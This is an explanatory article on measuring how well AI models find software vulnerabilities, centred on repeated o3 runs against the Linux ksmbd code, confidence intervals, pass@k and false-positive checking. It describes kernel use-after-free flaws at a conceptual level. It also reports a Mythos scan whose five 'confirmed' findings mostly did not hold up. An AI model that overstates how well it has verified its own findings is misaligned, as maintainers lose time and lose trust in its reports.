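# Repeated Runs, False Positives and the Cost per Valid Bug in AI Vulnerability Finding

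## The o3 experiment on the Linux kernel and the terms it needs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can exploit to do harm, such as reading private data or crashing a server. The CVE Program's *Terminology*, a glossary from the body that catalogues known vulnerabilities, defines the harm as damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. Security researchers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. They can now also give source code to a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, and ask whether the code contains a vulnerability.

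Language models have found real, previously unknown flaws in widely used programs, but it is harder to say how well they do this. A model produces its text partly by chance, so the same model with the same instructions may report a real flaw on one attempt and miss it on the next. Many of its reports also describe flaws that do not exist. A reader who learns only that a model found a bug does not know how many attempts that took, or how many false reports a person had to read.

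An experiment from May 2025 shows these difficulties on a small scale. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. His *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025) gives counts of the failures as well as the success, which is why people still cite the case. The counts are out of date as a measure of what models can do. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) describes the systems of 2025 as little more than a chatbot told to look for bugs, and contrasts them with newer agents that refine an attack step by step. The Internet Security Research Group judges in *vulns and llms* (2026) that most AI-written reports reaching open-source projects in 2025 were junk, while one that arrives in 2026 probably points to a real bug.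 But Heelan's set-up was simple enough to illustrate almost every term needed to measure the newer systems.

### The bug Heelan already knew

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB3 protocol. Remote machines can send it requests, so an attacker with no account on the server may be able to exploit a flaw in it. He had begun the audit as a break from building tools around language models, and he found several bugs by hand. When OpenAI released o3, he used those bugs as a quick test of the model because he already knew the right answers.

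The vulnerability he used is CVE-2025-37778. A CVE number identifies a specific vulnerability so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. It does not certify that the flaw is dangerous. The kernel team is "overly cautious" in assigning the numbers, according to the Linux kernel documentation, because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and this is often not evident when a developer fixes it.

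CVE-2025-37778 is a use-after-free. A program is given a block of memory, stores its address in a pointer, and frees the block when finished. Other code may then reuse that memory. If the program follows the old pointer, it reads or overwrites whatever is there now. The result may be only a crash, but MITRE's *CWE-416*, the entry for this weakness in a public catalogue of software flaws, also lists leaked data and the execution of an attacker's code.

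In ksmbd, the block of memory is a record of the logged-in user. When a client with a valid session logs in again through Kerberos, a common login protocol, the code frees that record and calls a second function that should replace it. According to *CVE-2025-37778 Detail* (2025), NIST's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the second function can return without doing so, and the server then uses the freed record. To spot this, a reader has to work out how an attacker brings the session into the valid state, find a path that skips the replacement, and notice that other code still uses the record. Heelan rated the bug as neither trivial nor very hard. He could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes, and tracing it from the arrival of a network packet to the error means reading about 3,300 lines of code.

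A known vulnerability that a tester hopes to see in a model's output is called a target bug in what follows.

### One hundred runs on 3,300 lines

Heelan sent each request to o3 through the plain API, the interface through which programs call a model. o3 had no tools, so it could not run code, look up a missing function or test a suspected bug. The harness is everything that surrounds the model in such an experiment: the prompt, the supplied code, any tools, and any loops or checking steps. Heelan's harness was a prompt, a file of code and a script that repeated the request.

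He wanted to choose the code by a method that an automated system could also use. He took the function that handles the "session setup" command, added the functions it calls to a depth of three, and included the routines that receive a request, pass it to the right handler and close the connection. He reasoned that without those routines, the model would have to guess how the data structures were created and would report more false bugs. The code came to about 27,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for.

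Heelan stopped at a depth of three because he needed that depth to include everything relevant to CVE-2025-37778, but someone searching for an unknown bug could not have known that. He also told o3 to look specifically for use-after-free flaws. The experiment therefore measured how often o3 finds a bug when a person has already given it the right code and named the type of error, which is easier than finding the same bug in the whole kernel.

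The rest of the prompt described ksmbd and the attackers it has to withstand. To limit false alarms, Heelan told the model in *system_prompt_uafs.prompt* to check every condition on the path to a suspected flaw and to prefer no report over a false one. He had not run enough tests to know whether any of this helped.

A run is one attempt by a model from a fresh start. Heelan made 100 runs with o3 and, for comparison, 100 with each of two Anthropic models. He later gave o3 a larger input, which the last row of the table covers.

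| Model | Code supplied | Runs | Runs that found CVE-2025-37778 | Runs that reported no bug | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 100 | 8 | 66 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 lines | 100 | 3 | not stated | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 lines | 100 | 0 | not stated | not stated |
| o3 | 12,000 lines | 100 | 1 | not stated | not stated |

The hit rate is the share of runs in which the model reports a given target bug. For o3 on the smaller input, it was 8 percent. Heelan applies the term "false negatives" to the 66 runs in which o3 reported no bug. But o3 also missed the target in the runs that produced only a false report, so it failed to find the bug in 92 of 100 runs. He also concludes that o3 performed two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but that comparison is based on eight successes against three, and counts this small leave a wide margin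 of error.

A finding is one vulnerability report, true or false, and a false positive is a finding that describes no real vulnerability. If each successful run produced one correct report, o3 produced 36 findings on the smaller input, of which 28 were wrong. The false discovery rate, which is the share of false reports among those a person has to read, was therefore 78 percent. Most writers call this share the false-positive rate, but that term is confusing because it could also refer to the 28 false reports per hundred runs, or 28 percent.

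### The unknown flaw in the larger input

Heelan next gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's command handlers at once. If that worked, a harness could supply whole files instead of assembling the code for each command separately. With the connection routines included, the input grew to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. He again made 100 runs, and o3 found the known bug in one of them.

While reading the other outputs, he found a report of a similar flaw that he had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. It became CVE-2025-37899. The logoff code belongs to a different command, so an input built around session setup would not have included it. The larger input cut the hit rate on the known bug to an eighth, but it also made it possible to find the new one.

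The flaw depends on the kernel handling two requests at the same time. SMB3 allows a client to attach two connections to one session, and the kernel may serve them on separate threads, which are streams of instructions that run side by side. Suppose one thread is using the user record while writing a file for the first connection, and a logoff request arrives on the second. The logoff code waits only for unfinished work on its own connection, then frees the record while the first thread is still using it. The kernel counts the requests using the session to avoid freeing it too early, but it kept no such count for the user record inside the session.

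The bug in the logoff function is hard to see without considering a second thread. The function waits, frees the record, and then sets the pointer to null, a value that means "points to nothing". MITRE recommends that last step, though only as a partial defence. A second thread running another function can try to use the record just after it is freed but before the pointer is reset. If that thread arrives slightly later, it finds the null value, and the server may crash. o3's report described this sequence correctly, including the connection that the logoff code fails to wait for. Heelan knew of no earlier public discussion of a language model finding a vulnerability of this nature.

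A finding becomes a valid bug when a stated check confirms it. Here the check was expert reading followed by acceptance from the code's maintainers. Heelan's patch, *ksmbd* (2025), removes the four lines that freed the record. The maintainer Namjae Jeon approved it, and it entered the code on 25 April 2025. NIST's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) followed on 20 May. Heelan describes no exploit and no test program that triggers the fault. Either would have been stronger evidence, but the flaw is plain enough in the source that few would doubt the bug is real.

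o3's report also exposed an error of Heelan's. His proposed fix for CVE-2025-37778 had been to set the pointer to null after freeing the record, and the logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable. He went back to o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos bug and found that some recommended the same inadequate fix, while others had noticed the problem with two connections. The remaining gap received a number of its own, which NIST's *CVE-2025-37924 Detail* (2025) records as another use-after-free in Kerberos authentication. That makes three CVE numbers around one unprotected user record, two of them for the same few lines. Anyone totting up o3's discoveries needs a rule for what counts as a distinct bug, meaning a valid bug counted once by its root cause however many runs report it.

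### What the published counts leave open

The figures for the smaller input add up to 102, although Heelan made 100 runs. He counts hits and silent runs by run but false positives by report, which probably explains the difference. The 26 remaining runs may have produced 28 false reports, or a run that found the target may also have reported something false. The discrepancy matters little here, because with 26 false reports the false discovery rate would be 76 percent. Mixing the two units could seriously distort a result with newer agents, which may file a dozen findings in one run.

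The hit rate for the new bug is less certain because Heelan never states one. He mentions a single report of it and does not say whether he searched the rest of the output for others. Simon Willison, who developed the command-line tool Heelan used for the experiment, puts the rate at 1 run in 100 in a link post also titled *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025). A June 2025 message from the Telegram channel linkersec, kept in the vulnerability database of CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives a rate of about 1 in 50.

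The second figure may come from Heelan's remark that the ratio of signal to noise was about 1 to 50 "in this case", which he doesn't break down. He may mean that o3 produced two correct reports in 100 runs, one of each bug, in which case the ratio doesn't measure how many false reports came with them. If the ratio instead compares correct findings with false ones, there must have been about 50 false reports, or about 100 if both bugs count as signal. The same comparison gives 1 to 3.5 on the smaller input. The difference between the two readings matters a good deal for triage, the work of reading findings and deciding which are real and important.

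It is also unclear how Heelan decided that a report was false. This matters because he was testing for CVE-2025-37778, and a script that checked each output only against that bug would have marked the report of the new bug, CVE-2025-37899, as a false positive. The report was valuable only because he read it as part of an open-ended search, in which any real vulnerability counts and nobody knows how many there are. He may have given the 28 false positives the same attention, but he does not describe doing so.

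Repeating the experiment exactly might not settle these points, because Heelan deleted the code file before writing the post and had to rebuild it. He believes the new version is effectively identical but did not rerun the experiment.

Heelan does not report what the o3 experiment cost. The input sizes imply that the two sets of runs took in about 12.7 million tokens, but he gives neither the volume of output nor the hours he spent reading it. For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), Heelan had agents write working attacks on a small JavaScript interpreter. He reports making ten runs per agent with a limit of 30 million tokens each, which cost about $30 on Claude Opus 4.5. A program could check those attacks by trying them, so nobody had to read through doubtful reports. In a 2025 reply to a reader, Heelan had argued that it is acceptable for a model to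 produce 99 percent nonsense as long as something can filter it out. In the o3 experiment he did the filtering himself, and he admitted that with so many false reports he might not have read each one closely enough to notice o3's better fix.

Others soon returned to the same bug, CVE-2025-37778. Caleb Gross, who publishes as noperator, built a tool that uses CodeQL, a program for searching source code, to list every place where ksmbd might use freed memory. noperator's *slice* (2025) reports 1,722 candidates, of which 217 remained after Gross limited the call depth. The small model GPT-5 mini cut these to about nine, which the larger GPT-5 then examined. The tool found the bug in all ten runs, at an average cost of $3.35 a run, and Gross repeated the figure of roughly three dollars in a talk that October.

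Ten out of ten is a far better practical result than 8 out of 100, but Gross used both newer models and a different harness, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. He also knew which bug his CodeQL search had to find when he wrote it, much as Heelan knew the bug when he chose his call depth. One of the ten runs returned a second finding that Gross had not yet reviewed when he published, so his false discovery rate was still unsettled. The $3.35 covers the model calls but not his time.

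Comparing these two results with each other, or either with a newer one, requires the hit rate (the chance that a run finds the bug), the share of findings that are false, the number of distinct bugs, and the cost per valid bug. That cost is all spending on the search, including failed runs and checking, divided by the number of distinct valid bugs found. Heelan's post gives the hit rate for one known bug at two input sizes and the share of false findings at one of them. The number of distinct bugs depends on how one counts the Kerberos fixes, and the post does not give the cost.

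## Estimating the chance of finding a bug from repeated runs

o3 found CVE-2025-37778 in 8 of 100 runs, but its true chance of finding the bug in any one run may not be 8 percent. Another 100 runs on the same code could easily have produced 5 hits, or 12. Anyone who wants to plan a search around a hit rate, or compare it with another model's, needs to know how far luck could have moved it.

The usual starting point is to assume that every run has the same probability p of reporting the target bug, called the true hit rate, and that the outcome of one run doesn't affect the next. These assumptions are reasonable for the o3 experiment. Heelan told a reader of his post that he finds it most useful to think of language models much like fuzzers, as a way to draw samples from a distribution. The assumptions would fit poorly if the provider replaced the model halfway through, or if later runs could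 read notes left by earlier ones.

With c hits in n runs, the natural estimate of p is c/n, provided the tester chose n beforehand. A tester who stops at the first hit and reports "1 in n" will, on average, greatly overestimate p. For a bug with a true hit rate of 8 percent, such reports average 22 percent, because a lucky hit on the first or second run is reported as a rate of 100 or 50 percent.

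A similar problem affects CVE-2025-37899, which Heelan was not looking for. When a tester notices a bug only because it turned up, the hit rate calculated for it tends to be too high. Suppose ksmbd contained thirty bugs that o3 each finds once in a thousand runs. Two or three of them would probably turn up in any batch of 100 runs, and each of those would appear to have a hit rate of 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

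### An interval around the hit rate

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated experiments. The textbook interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r = c/n is the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. With few hits, the bell curve is a poor approximation, as Heelan's four results show.

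| Experiment | Hits in 100 runs | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 | 2.7% to 13.3% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

Two of the textbook intervals include negative hit rates. The one for Sonnet 3.5 has zero width, as though 100 misses proved that the model could never find the bug. When the true rate is 1 percent, 37 percent of 100-run experiments produce no hits, and the resulting zero-width interval misses the true rate. The textbook method therefore captures the true rate only about 63 percent of the time.

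The Wilson interval, in the last column, avoids this by working backwards. It contains every value of p for which the observed count would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p itself and not from the observed rate. Writing z for 1.96, its two ends are

(c + z²/2 ± z√(c(n − c)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

For o3, the interval is (9.92 ± 5.65)/103.84, or 4.1 to 15.0 percent. The method is still approximate. With 100 runs and a true rate of 1 percent, the interval contains the true rate about 92 percent of the time, which is short of 95 percent but far better than 63 percent.

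Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such methods on 80,000 simulated sets of test results with known success rates. Textbook 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time with 100 trials, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which takes its limits from a Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c) distribution. The two give nearly the same answer for o3. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson for yes-or-no results. In its simulations, Wilson intervals had close to 95 percent coverage for samples of 15 to 100, while the popular bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, reached only 69 percent at 15 and 91 percent at 100. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(8, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` calculates the Wilson interval.

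Gross's later result of ten hits in ten runs on the same bug gives a Wilson interval of 72 to 100 percent. That is clearly above any of o3's results, but it is still consistent with a tool that misses the bug one time in four. A tester would need 73 hits in a row to raise the lower end of the interval to 95 percent.

### Testing whether o3 beat Sonnet 3.7

Heelan concluded from 8 hits against 3 that o3 was two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7. Fisher's exact test is a suitable check because it doesn't assume a bell curve. It assumes that the two models have the same hit rate and calculates how often 11 hits scattered at random over 200 runs would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3, in either direction. This probability, the p-value, is 0.21, so two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in five.

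So the data do not show that o3 was better at finding this bug, or that the models were equal. A rough 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two hit rates runs from 0.7 to almost 10. If the true rates were 8 and 3 percent, a tester would need about 350 runs with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 0.05 significance level.

The same test supports Heelan's other comparisons more strongly. Comparing o3's 8 hits with Sonnet 3.5's none gives a p-value of 0.007. Comparing o3's 8 hits with its 1 hit on the larger input gives 0.035, which is reasonable though not overwhelming evidence that the extra code lowered its hit rate. The intervals for these two o3 results overlap slightly, so a reader can't test a difference just by checking for overlap.

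These p-values account only for chance variation between runs on one bug with one prompt, so they can't establish which model is better at finding bugs in general. Results from newer and larger experiments also vary considerably between repetitions. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), the same harness change reduced GPT-5.5's confirmed bugs by 17 in one repetition and increased them by 5 in the next.

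### From a hit rate to pass@k

People who search for bugs with a model rarely stop at one run, so they need the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, known as pass@k. If p were known, this would be easy. All k runs miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Replacing p with c/n gives an estimate of pass@k that is biased downwards, because an overestimate of the hit rate raises pass@k by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. For o3 and k = 10, the estimate is 1 − 0.92^10, or 56.6 percent. If one tester measures 4 percent and another 12 percent for a bug whose true rate is 8 percent, their average hit rate is right, but their estimates of pass@10 are 34 and 72 percent. These average 53 percent, below the 56.6 percent that the true rate gives.

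Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most people now use. They were testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and generated 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems. Their method uses the n runs that a tester already has and considers every possible group of k among them. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(n, k) groups in all, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of misses. The share of groups with at least one hit is therefore

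1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

For o3, which had eight hits in 100 runs, pass@10 is the chance that a random group of ten runs contains at least one hit. The first hit falls outside the group with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99 if the first did too, and so on down to 83/93 for the eighth. The product of these eight fractions, 0.417, is the chance that the group contains no hits, so pass@10 is 58.3 percent. Multiplying fractions also avoids the enormous numbers that the formula otherwise produces.

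The bias disappears because any k of the n runs, chosen before the experiment starts, have a probability of exactly (1 − p)^k of all missing. The estimator averages over all such groups, and this average also has the expected value (1 − p)^k, even though the groups share runs. Chen and colleagues prove this algebraically by weighting the estimate for each possible number of hits i by its binomial probability and using the identity C(n, i) × C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, i). The sum then reduces to (1 − p)^k multiplied by the total probability of a binomial distribution, which is 1. Putting c/n into the simple formula is equivalent to drawing k runs with replacement, so one miss can count several times. They found that the resulting bias had not fully disappeared even when n was more than five times k.

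An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. When only one run succeeds (c = 1), the formula reduces to k/n. o3's single hit on the larger input gives a sensible pass@10 of 10 percent, but a pass@100 of 100 percent, which only restates that one of the 100 runs succeeded. Putting the ends of the Wilson interval into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a plausible range of 16 to 99.6 percent for pass@100. For o3 on the smaller input, the range for pass@10 is 34 to 80 percent. It is therefore wise to make n several times larger than the k of interest.

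The same equation gives the number of runs to plan for. For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, (1 − p)^k must be at most 0.05, so k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). That is 36 runs at a hit rate of 8 percent and 299 at 1 percent. Because the hit rates are uncertain, the plausible range is 19 to 72 runs in the first case and 54 to about 1,700 in the second.

### When bugs differ in difficulty

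The formula for pass@k uses p, the hit rate for a single bug, but benchmarks often publish only the average hit rate across many bugs. Using that average as p can overstate the mean pass@k. Suppose a benchmark has two bugs, one with a hit rate of 16 percent and the other with a hit rate of zero. Ten runs find the first bug 83 percent of the time and never find the second, so the mean pass@10 is 41 percent. Putting the average hit rate of 8 percent into the formula gives 57 percent.

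The error always goes in this direction because pass@k rises more slowly as the hit rate increases. A bug with a hit rate above the mean therefore raises the average pass@k by less than a bug equally far below the mean lowers it. Calculating pass@k for each bug and then averaging the results avoids the error.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability, using five prompts and repeating everything three times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the known bug in 38 of its 60 runs, or 63 percent. If that rate applied to every bug, three runs would have a 95 percent chance of finding any given one. But no model found the bug in one of the plugins in any of 90 attempts, which limited each model's average to at most 75 percent in these runs.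 Claude's hit rate was zero on that bug and 84 percent across the other three, so the 63 percent average does not describe its performance on either group.

The missed bug was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in a visitor's browser. The plugin first makes the attacker's text safe, then rewrites it in a way that undoes the protection. In the logs, models that examined the relevant line saw the first step and concluded that the code was secure. More runs with the same prompts might not have helped much. However, each model made only 15 attempts on this plugin, and 15 misses are compatible with an average hit rate as high as 20 percent.

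Sometimes a hit rate is zero because the harness leaves out the vulnerable code. Heelan's smaller input did not contain the logoff code, so no number of runs on it could have revealed CVE-2025-37899. *The History Is the Detector* (2026), which uses past security fixes to select suspicious code for a model to judge, also points out that repetition can recover a bug the model misjudged, but not one in code that the earlier steps never selected.

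A larger test indicates how common the intermediate cases are. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) used 95 CVEs that AISLE, a company selling AI vulnerability detection, had found with its own system. It ran ten small, cheap models over the affected files four times each, both with and without a generated briefing about the code. In 62 percent of the cases where a model found a CVE, it did so in only some of the four passes. A single pass found on average 68 percent of what four passes found. The scores for multiple passes are averages over all possible subsets of the four, calculated for each CVE, so they avoid the mistake described above.

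Models were much more consistent on the reference bugs in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), where 85 percent of those they found appeared in all five runs. However, the test used small JavaScript samples, and its reference bugs were ones that Snyk's conventional code scanner had already reported. Half of the models' findings outside that list appeared in only one of the five runs. How repeatable a model seems therefore depends heavily on which bugs the tester chose.

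### Overdispersion and the "Silent Failures" study

Results are overdispersed when they vary more than coin tosses with the assumed probabilities would. Simecek and colleagues tested for overdispersion by comparing two descriptions of the repeated passes, both of which assume that a model's hit rate on a CVE depends on the model's general strength and the CVE's difficulty. In the binomial version, each pass is a coin toss with exactly the predicted probability. In the beta-binomial version, the true probability for each pairing of model and CVE varies randomly around the prediction, and all passes on that pairing share it. The smaller the parameter κ (kappa), the more widely the true probabilities scatter around the predictions.

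The beta-binomial version fitted much better, by 155 points (standard error 21) on a measure of predictive accuracy. Passes by the same model on the same CVE were more alike than the model's general strength and the CVE's difficulty could explain, so an extra pass raises the chance of finding the bug by less than it would if passes were independent.

The intervals given earlier for the o3 experiment may still be valid despite this overdispersion. If a model is unusually good or bad at one particular bug, repeated runs on that bug can still be independent, and the Wilson interval remains valid for it. Overdispersion of this kind matters when someone predicts results for untested pairings or puts error bars on a benchmark total. If it arises because the provider's service changed during the experiment, even the interval for a single bug is too narrow. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks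 as Random Variables*, found strong overdispersion in a mathematics contest and a test of tool-using agents. Allowing for it hardly changed the ranking of agents, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty, which matters most for claims that one agent narrowly beats another.

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026), by Simecek, Čadek and Buran, is a workshop paper from ICML, a machine learning conference. They ran each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 public CVEs, for a total of 25,000 trials. Their statistical model allowed for three separate dimensions of skill, but substantial overdispersion remained, with κ at about 6.8. If κ is defined as in HoF-Bench, the variance of the number of hits in ten runs is a little more than twice what the binomial predicts. A pairing of model and CVE with a predicted hit rate of 8 percent would then have an expected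 pass@10 of about 41 percent, compared with 57 percent under the binomial.

The target was at least an 80 percent chance of finding at least 45 of the 50 CVEs. The model that did best in a single pass would find an average of 26.7 per pass, and repeating it enough times to reach the target would cost $41. A portfolio of cheap models reached the target for less than $1. Repeated runs are an expensive way to find bugs that a model usually misses, and a different model may not have the same blind spot.

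However, Simecek, Čadek and Buran chose CVEs that models sometimes found and sometimes missed. This is a good way to study variation, but it affects every headline number. Leaving out bugs that models find every time makes a single run look less reliable than it would on ordinary code, so 26.7 out of 50 is not an estimate of the share of bugs a scan normally finds. Leaving out bugs that models never find makes repetition look more effective, because it guarantees that more scanning will eventually find more bugs.

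HoF-Bench did not select its CVEs for variability. Ten models with eight passes each found 85 of its 95 CVEs, just under 90 percent, so a similar target could not have been met there. Mixing models still helped, but by less. Twelve passes split between three cheap models found 70 CVEs for $66, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128. The evidence that mixing models works better than repeating one is therefore fairly good, but the saving of more than fortyfold is probably due in large part to the choice of CVEs. Neither set of costs includes the human work of reading the findings.

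### One success, any success or every success

Three measures of success are common, and the same data can make a model look hopeless or impressive depending on which one a report uses.

| Measure | What it estimates | Formula | o3 on 3,300 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | chance that a single run finds the bug | c/n | 8% |
| pass@k | chance that at least one of k runs finds it | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) | 58% for k = 10 |
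| Success in every run | chance that all k runs find it | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | 0.6% for k = 2 |

pass@1 suits a developer who scans each change once and moves on. pass@k suits a researcher who can afford many runs and needs only one of them to work. Success in every run matters to someone who wants to treat a clean scan as evidence that the code is safe, since a tool that finds a bug only now and then offers little reassurance on the day it reports nothing. It is a demanding standard. With a true hit rate of 72 percent, the lower end of the interval for Gross's tool, ten hits in ten runs would happen only about 4 percent of the time.

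Consistent results across runs do not imply a high detection rate. Neef and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result in all three repetitions for 95 percent of its combinations of prompt and plugin, the highest figure of any model. But its overall detection rate was 48 percent, and many of its consistent results were misses.

A setting that improves one measure may harm another. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature helps with pass@100 because more varied attempts are more likely to include a good one. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour one model on pass@1 and another on pass@100.

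pass@k has a further condition that is easy to forget: somebody must be able to tell which of the k outputs is right. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best attempt. In their experiment, a version of Codex produced at least one correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5 percent of problems. When they had to choose one attempt without the tests, and took the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5 percent.

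Vulnerability research often lacks an oracle, because an open-ended search has no known answer to compare reports with. Ten runs of o3 on the smaller input would produce about three false reports on average and have a 58 percent chance of producing at least one correct one. That chance is of no practical use if nobody can tell the correct reports from the false ones. A majority vote wouldn't help, because o3 wrongly reported no bug in two thirds of the runs. pass@k is useful only with a way of checking findings, and its value depends on how good that check is and how much it costs.

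Published cyber scores use a mix of these measures. The appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the metric behind each of about fifteen benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute reports pass@1 on its hacking challenges, Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark uses pass@8, and OpenAI uses pass@16 on its simulated networks. On a task with a hit rate of 10 percent, these metrics would give scores of 10, 57 and 81 percent. Most of these tests involve breaking into something, and a program can usually confirm success, so the oracle exists, but the scores aren't comparable until they are converted to the same k.

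Reports on the same benchmark may also use different metrics. CVE-Bench asks models to exploit known flaws in 40 web applications, and its paper reports success within one attempt and within five. OpenAI reports mean pass@1 on 34 of those applications.

OpenAI's score for its capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, is harder to interpret. OpenAI makes 16 runs at each exercise and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (runs). If it uses the estimator from Chen and colleagues, an exercise with one success in 16 runs scores 75 percent, and one with two successes scores 95 percent. If the phrase means that OpenAI picks the most favourable 12 runs, an exercise with any success scores 100 percent, and the figure is equivalent to pass@16.

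A score labelled pass@1 can still involve this kind of selection. For ExploitBench, a set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Epoch AI calculates pass@1 with and without extra prompting to keep the model going, then takes the better result for each model on each task. Even if the prompting made no difference, picking the higher of two noisy scores would raise the average.

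## Checking which findings are valid and measuring false positives

A checker is the program, model or person that decides which findings are correct. Five common kinds of check, from weakest to strongest, are a second look by the model that wrote the report, a review by another model, a test that runs the code and triggers the fault, a review by a human expert, and acceptance by the people who maintain the software. This order is approximate, because an expert can misjudge a fault that a test program would settle quickly, and a test program doesn't show whether the fault matters.

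### Review by a model

The cheapest check is to give a model its own report and ask whether the report is correct. This can catch careless errors, such as missing a condition a few lines above the suspect code. It is less likely to catch an error that comes from a wrong assumption about the program, because the model will probably make the same assumption again.

A scan in May 2026 of curl, a tool and code library for transferring data with more than twenty billion installations, illustrates the problem. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes the scan. Someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code. Several subagents read files in parallel, and the main session re-checked each suspected flaw against the source code before recording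 it. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

curl's security team spent some hours on the five and agreed with one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. In those three cases the model had probably read the code correctly and misjudged what curl promises to its users, which a second reading of the same code was unlikely to put right. One success in five is a tiny sample, with a Wilson interval of 4 to 62 percent, so it says little about how often the model's self-checks fail in general.

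A more demanding prompt can make the second check stricter. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) tested a system of the same name on eight open-source projects. Claude Opus 4 first flagged 376 pieces of code as possibly vulnerable. The same model was then told to act as a remote attacker with only a browser and no administrator's password, try several attacks, and record the step at which each one failed. Flaws that let attackers harm only their own data did not count. After this check, 190 findings remained.

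Nobody checked the 186 items that the model rejected, so it is unclear how many real flaws the stricter prompt excluded. The browser-only rule may have excluded real flaws in OpenSSL, where the number of flagged items fell from 28 to 3, because OpenSSL is a cryptographic library and many attacks on such a library don't involve a browser.

A different model is a better checker to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model that reported the bug. Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, because model judges often share blind spots, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that extra judges can then make a wrong answer more likely to pass. This can happen with majority voting. If a false report is convincing enough that each judge has a 60 percent chance of accepting it, a majority of three judges will accept it 65 percent of the time, and a majority of nine will accept it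 73 percent of the time. Voting improves the result only for reports that a single judge gets right more than half the time.

Checkers also make the opposite error and dismiss real flaws, but few published results count these mistakes. Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted them in *Sifting the Noise*. They gave AI agents the alerts from four conventional code scanners and asked which were false alarms. Their main test set was the OWASP Benchmark, 2,740 small Java programs written for testing scanners, of which 1,325 are safe. At least one scanner raised an alarm on 1,303 of the safe programs, or 98.3 percent. After the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4 in a harness called SWE-agent, reviewed the alerts, that share fell to 6.3 percent.

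On the vulnerable programs, however, the same agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws (22 percent) as false alarms. It dismissed about 1 percent of SQL injection flaws, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, but 77 percent of weak encryption flaws and 85 percent of weak hashing flaws. The agent can spot a SQL injection by following the attacker's input through the code, whereas spotting weak encryption requires knowing which algorithms are no longer good enough. It also tended to treat alerts about weak encryption as advice on good practice. A team that applied this filter automatically would get a much shorter list of alerts, but might never notice that most of the weak cryptography was missing from it.

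Results on real projects depended even more on the combination of model and harness. On 48 alerts from Java projects, GPT-5 in a harness called OpenHands removed 28 of 30 false alarms, but also 12 of 18 real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek Chat in the same harness removed only 12 of 31 false alarms, but lost no real vulnerabilities. These counts are calculated from the percentages in Xiong and Zhang. Reporting only the share of false alarms removed would make GPT-5 look far better than DeepSeek Chat.

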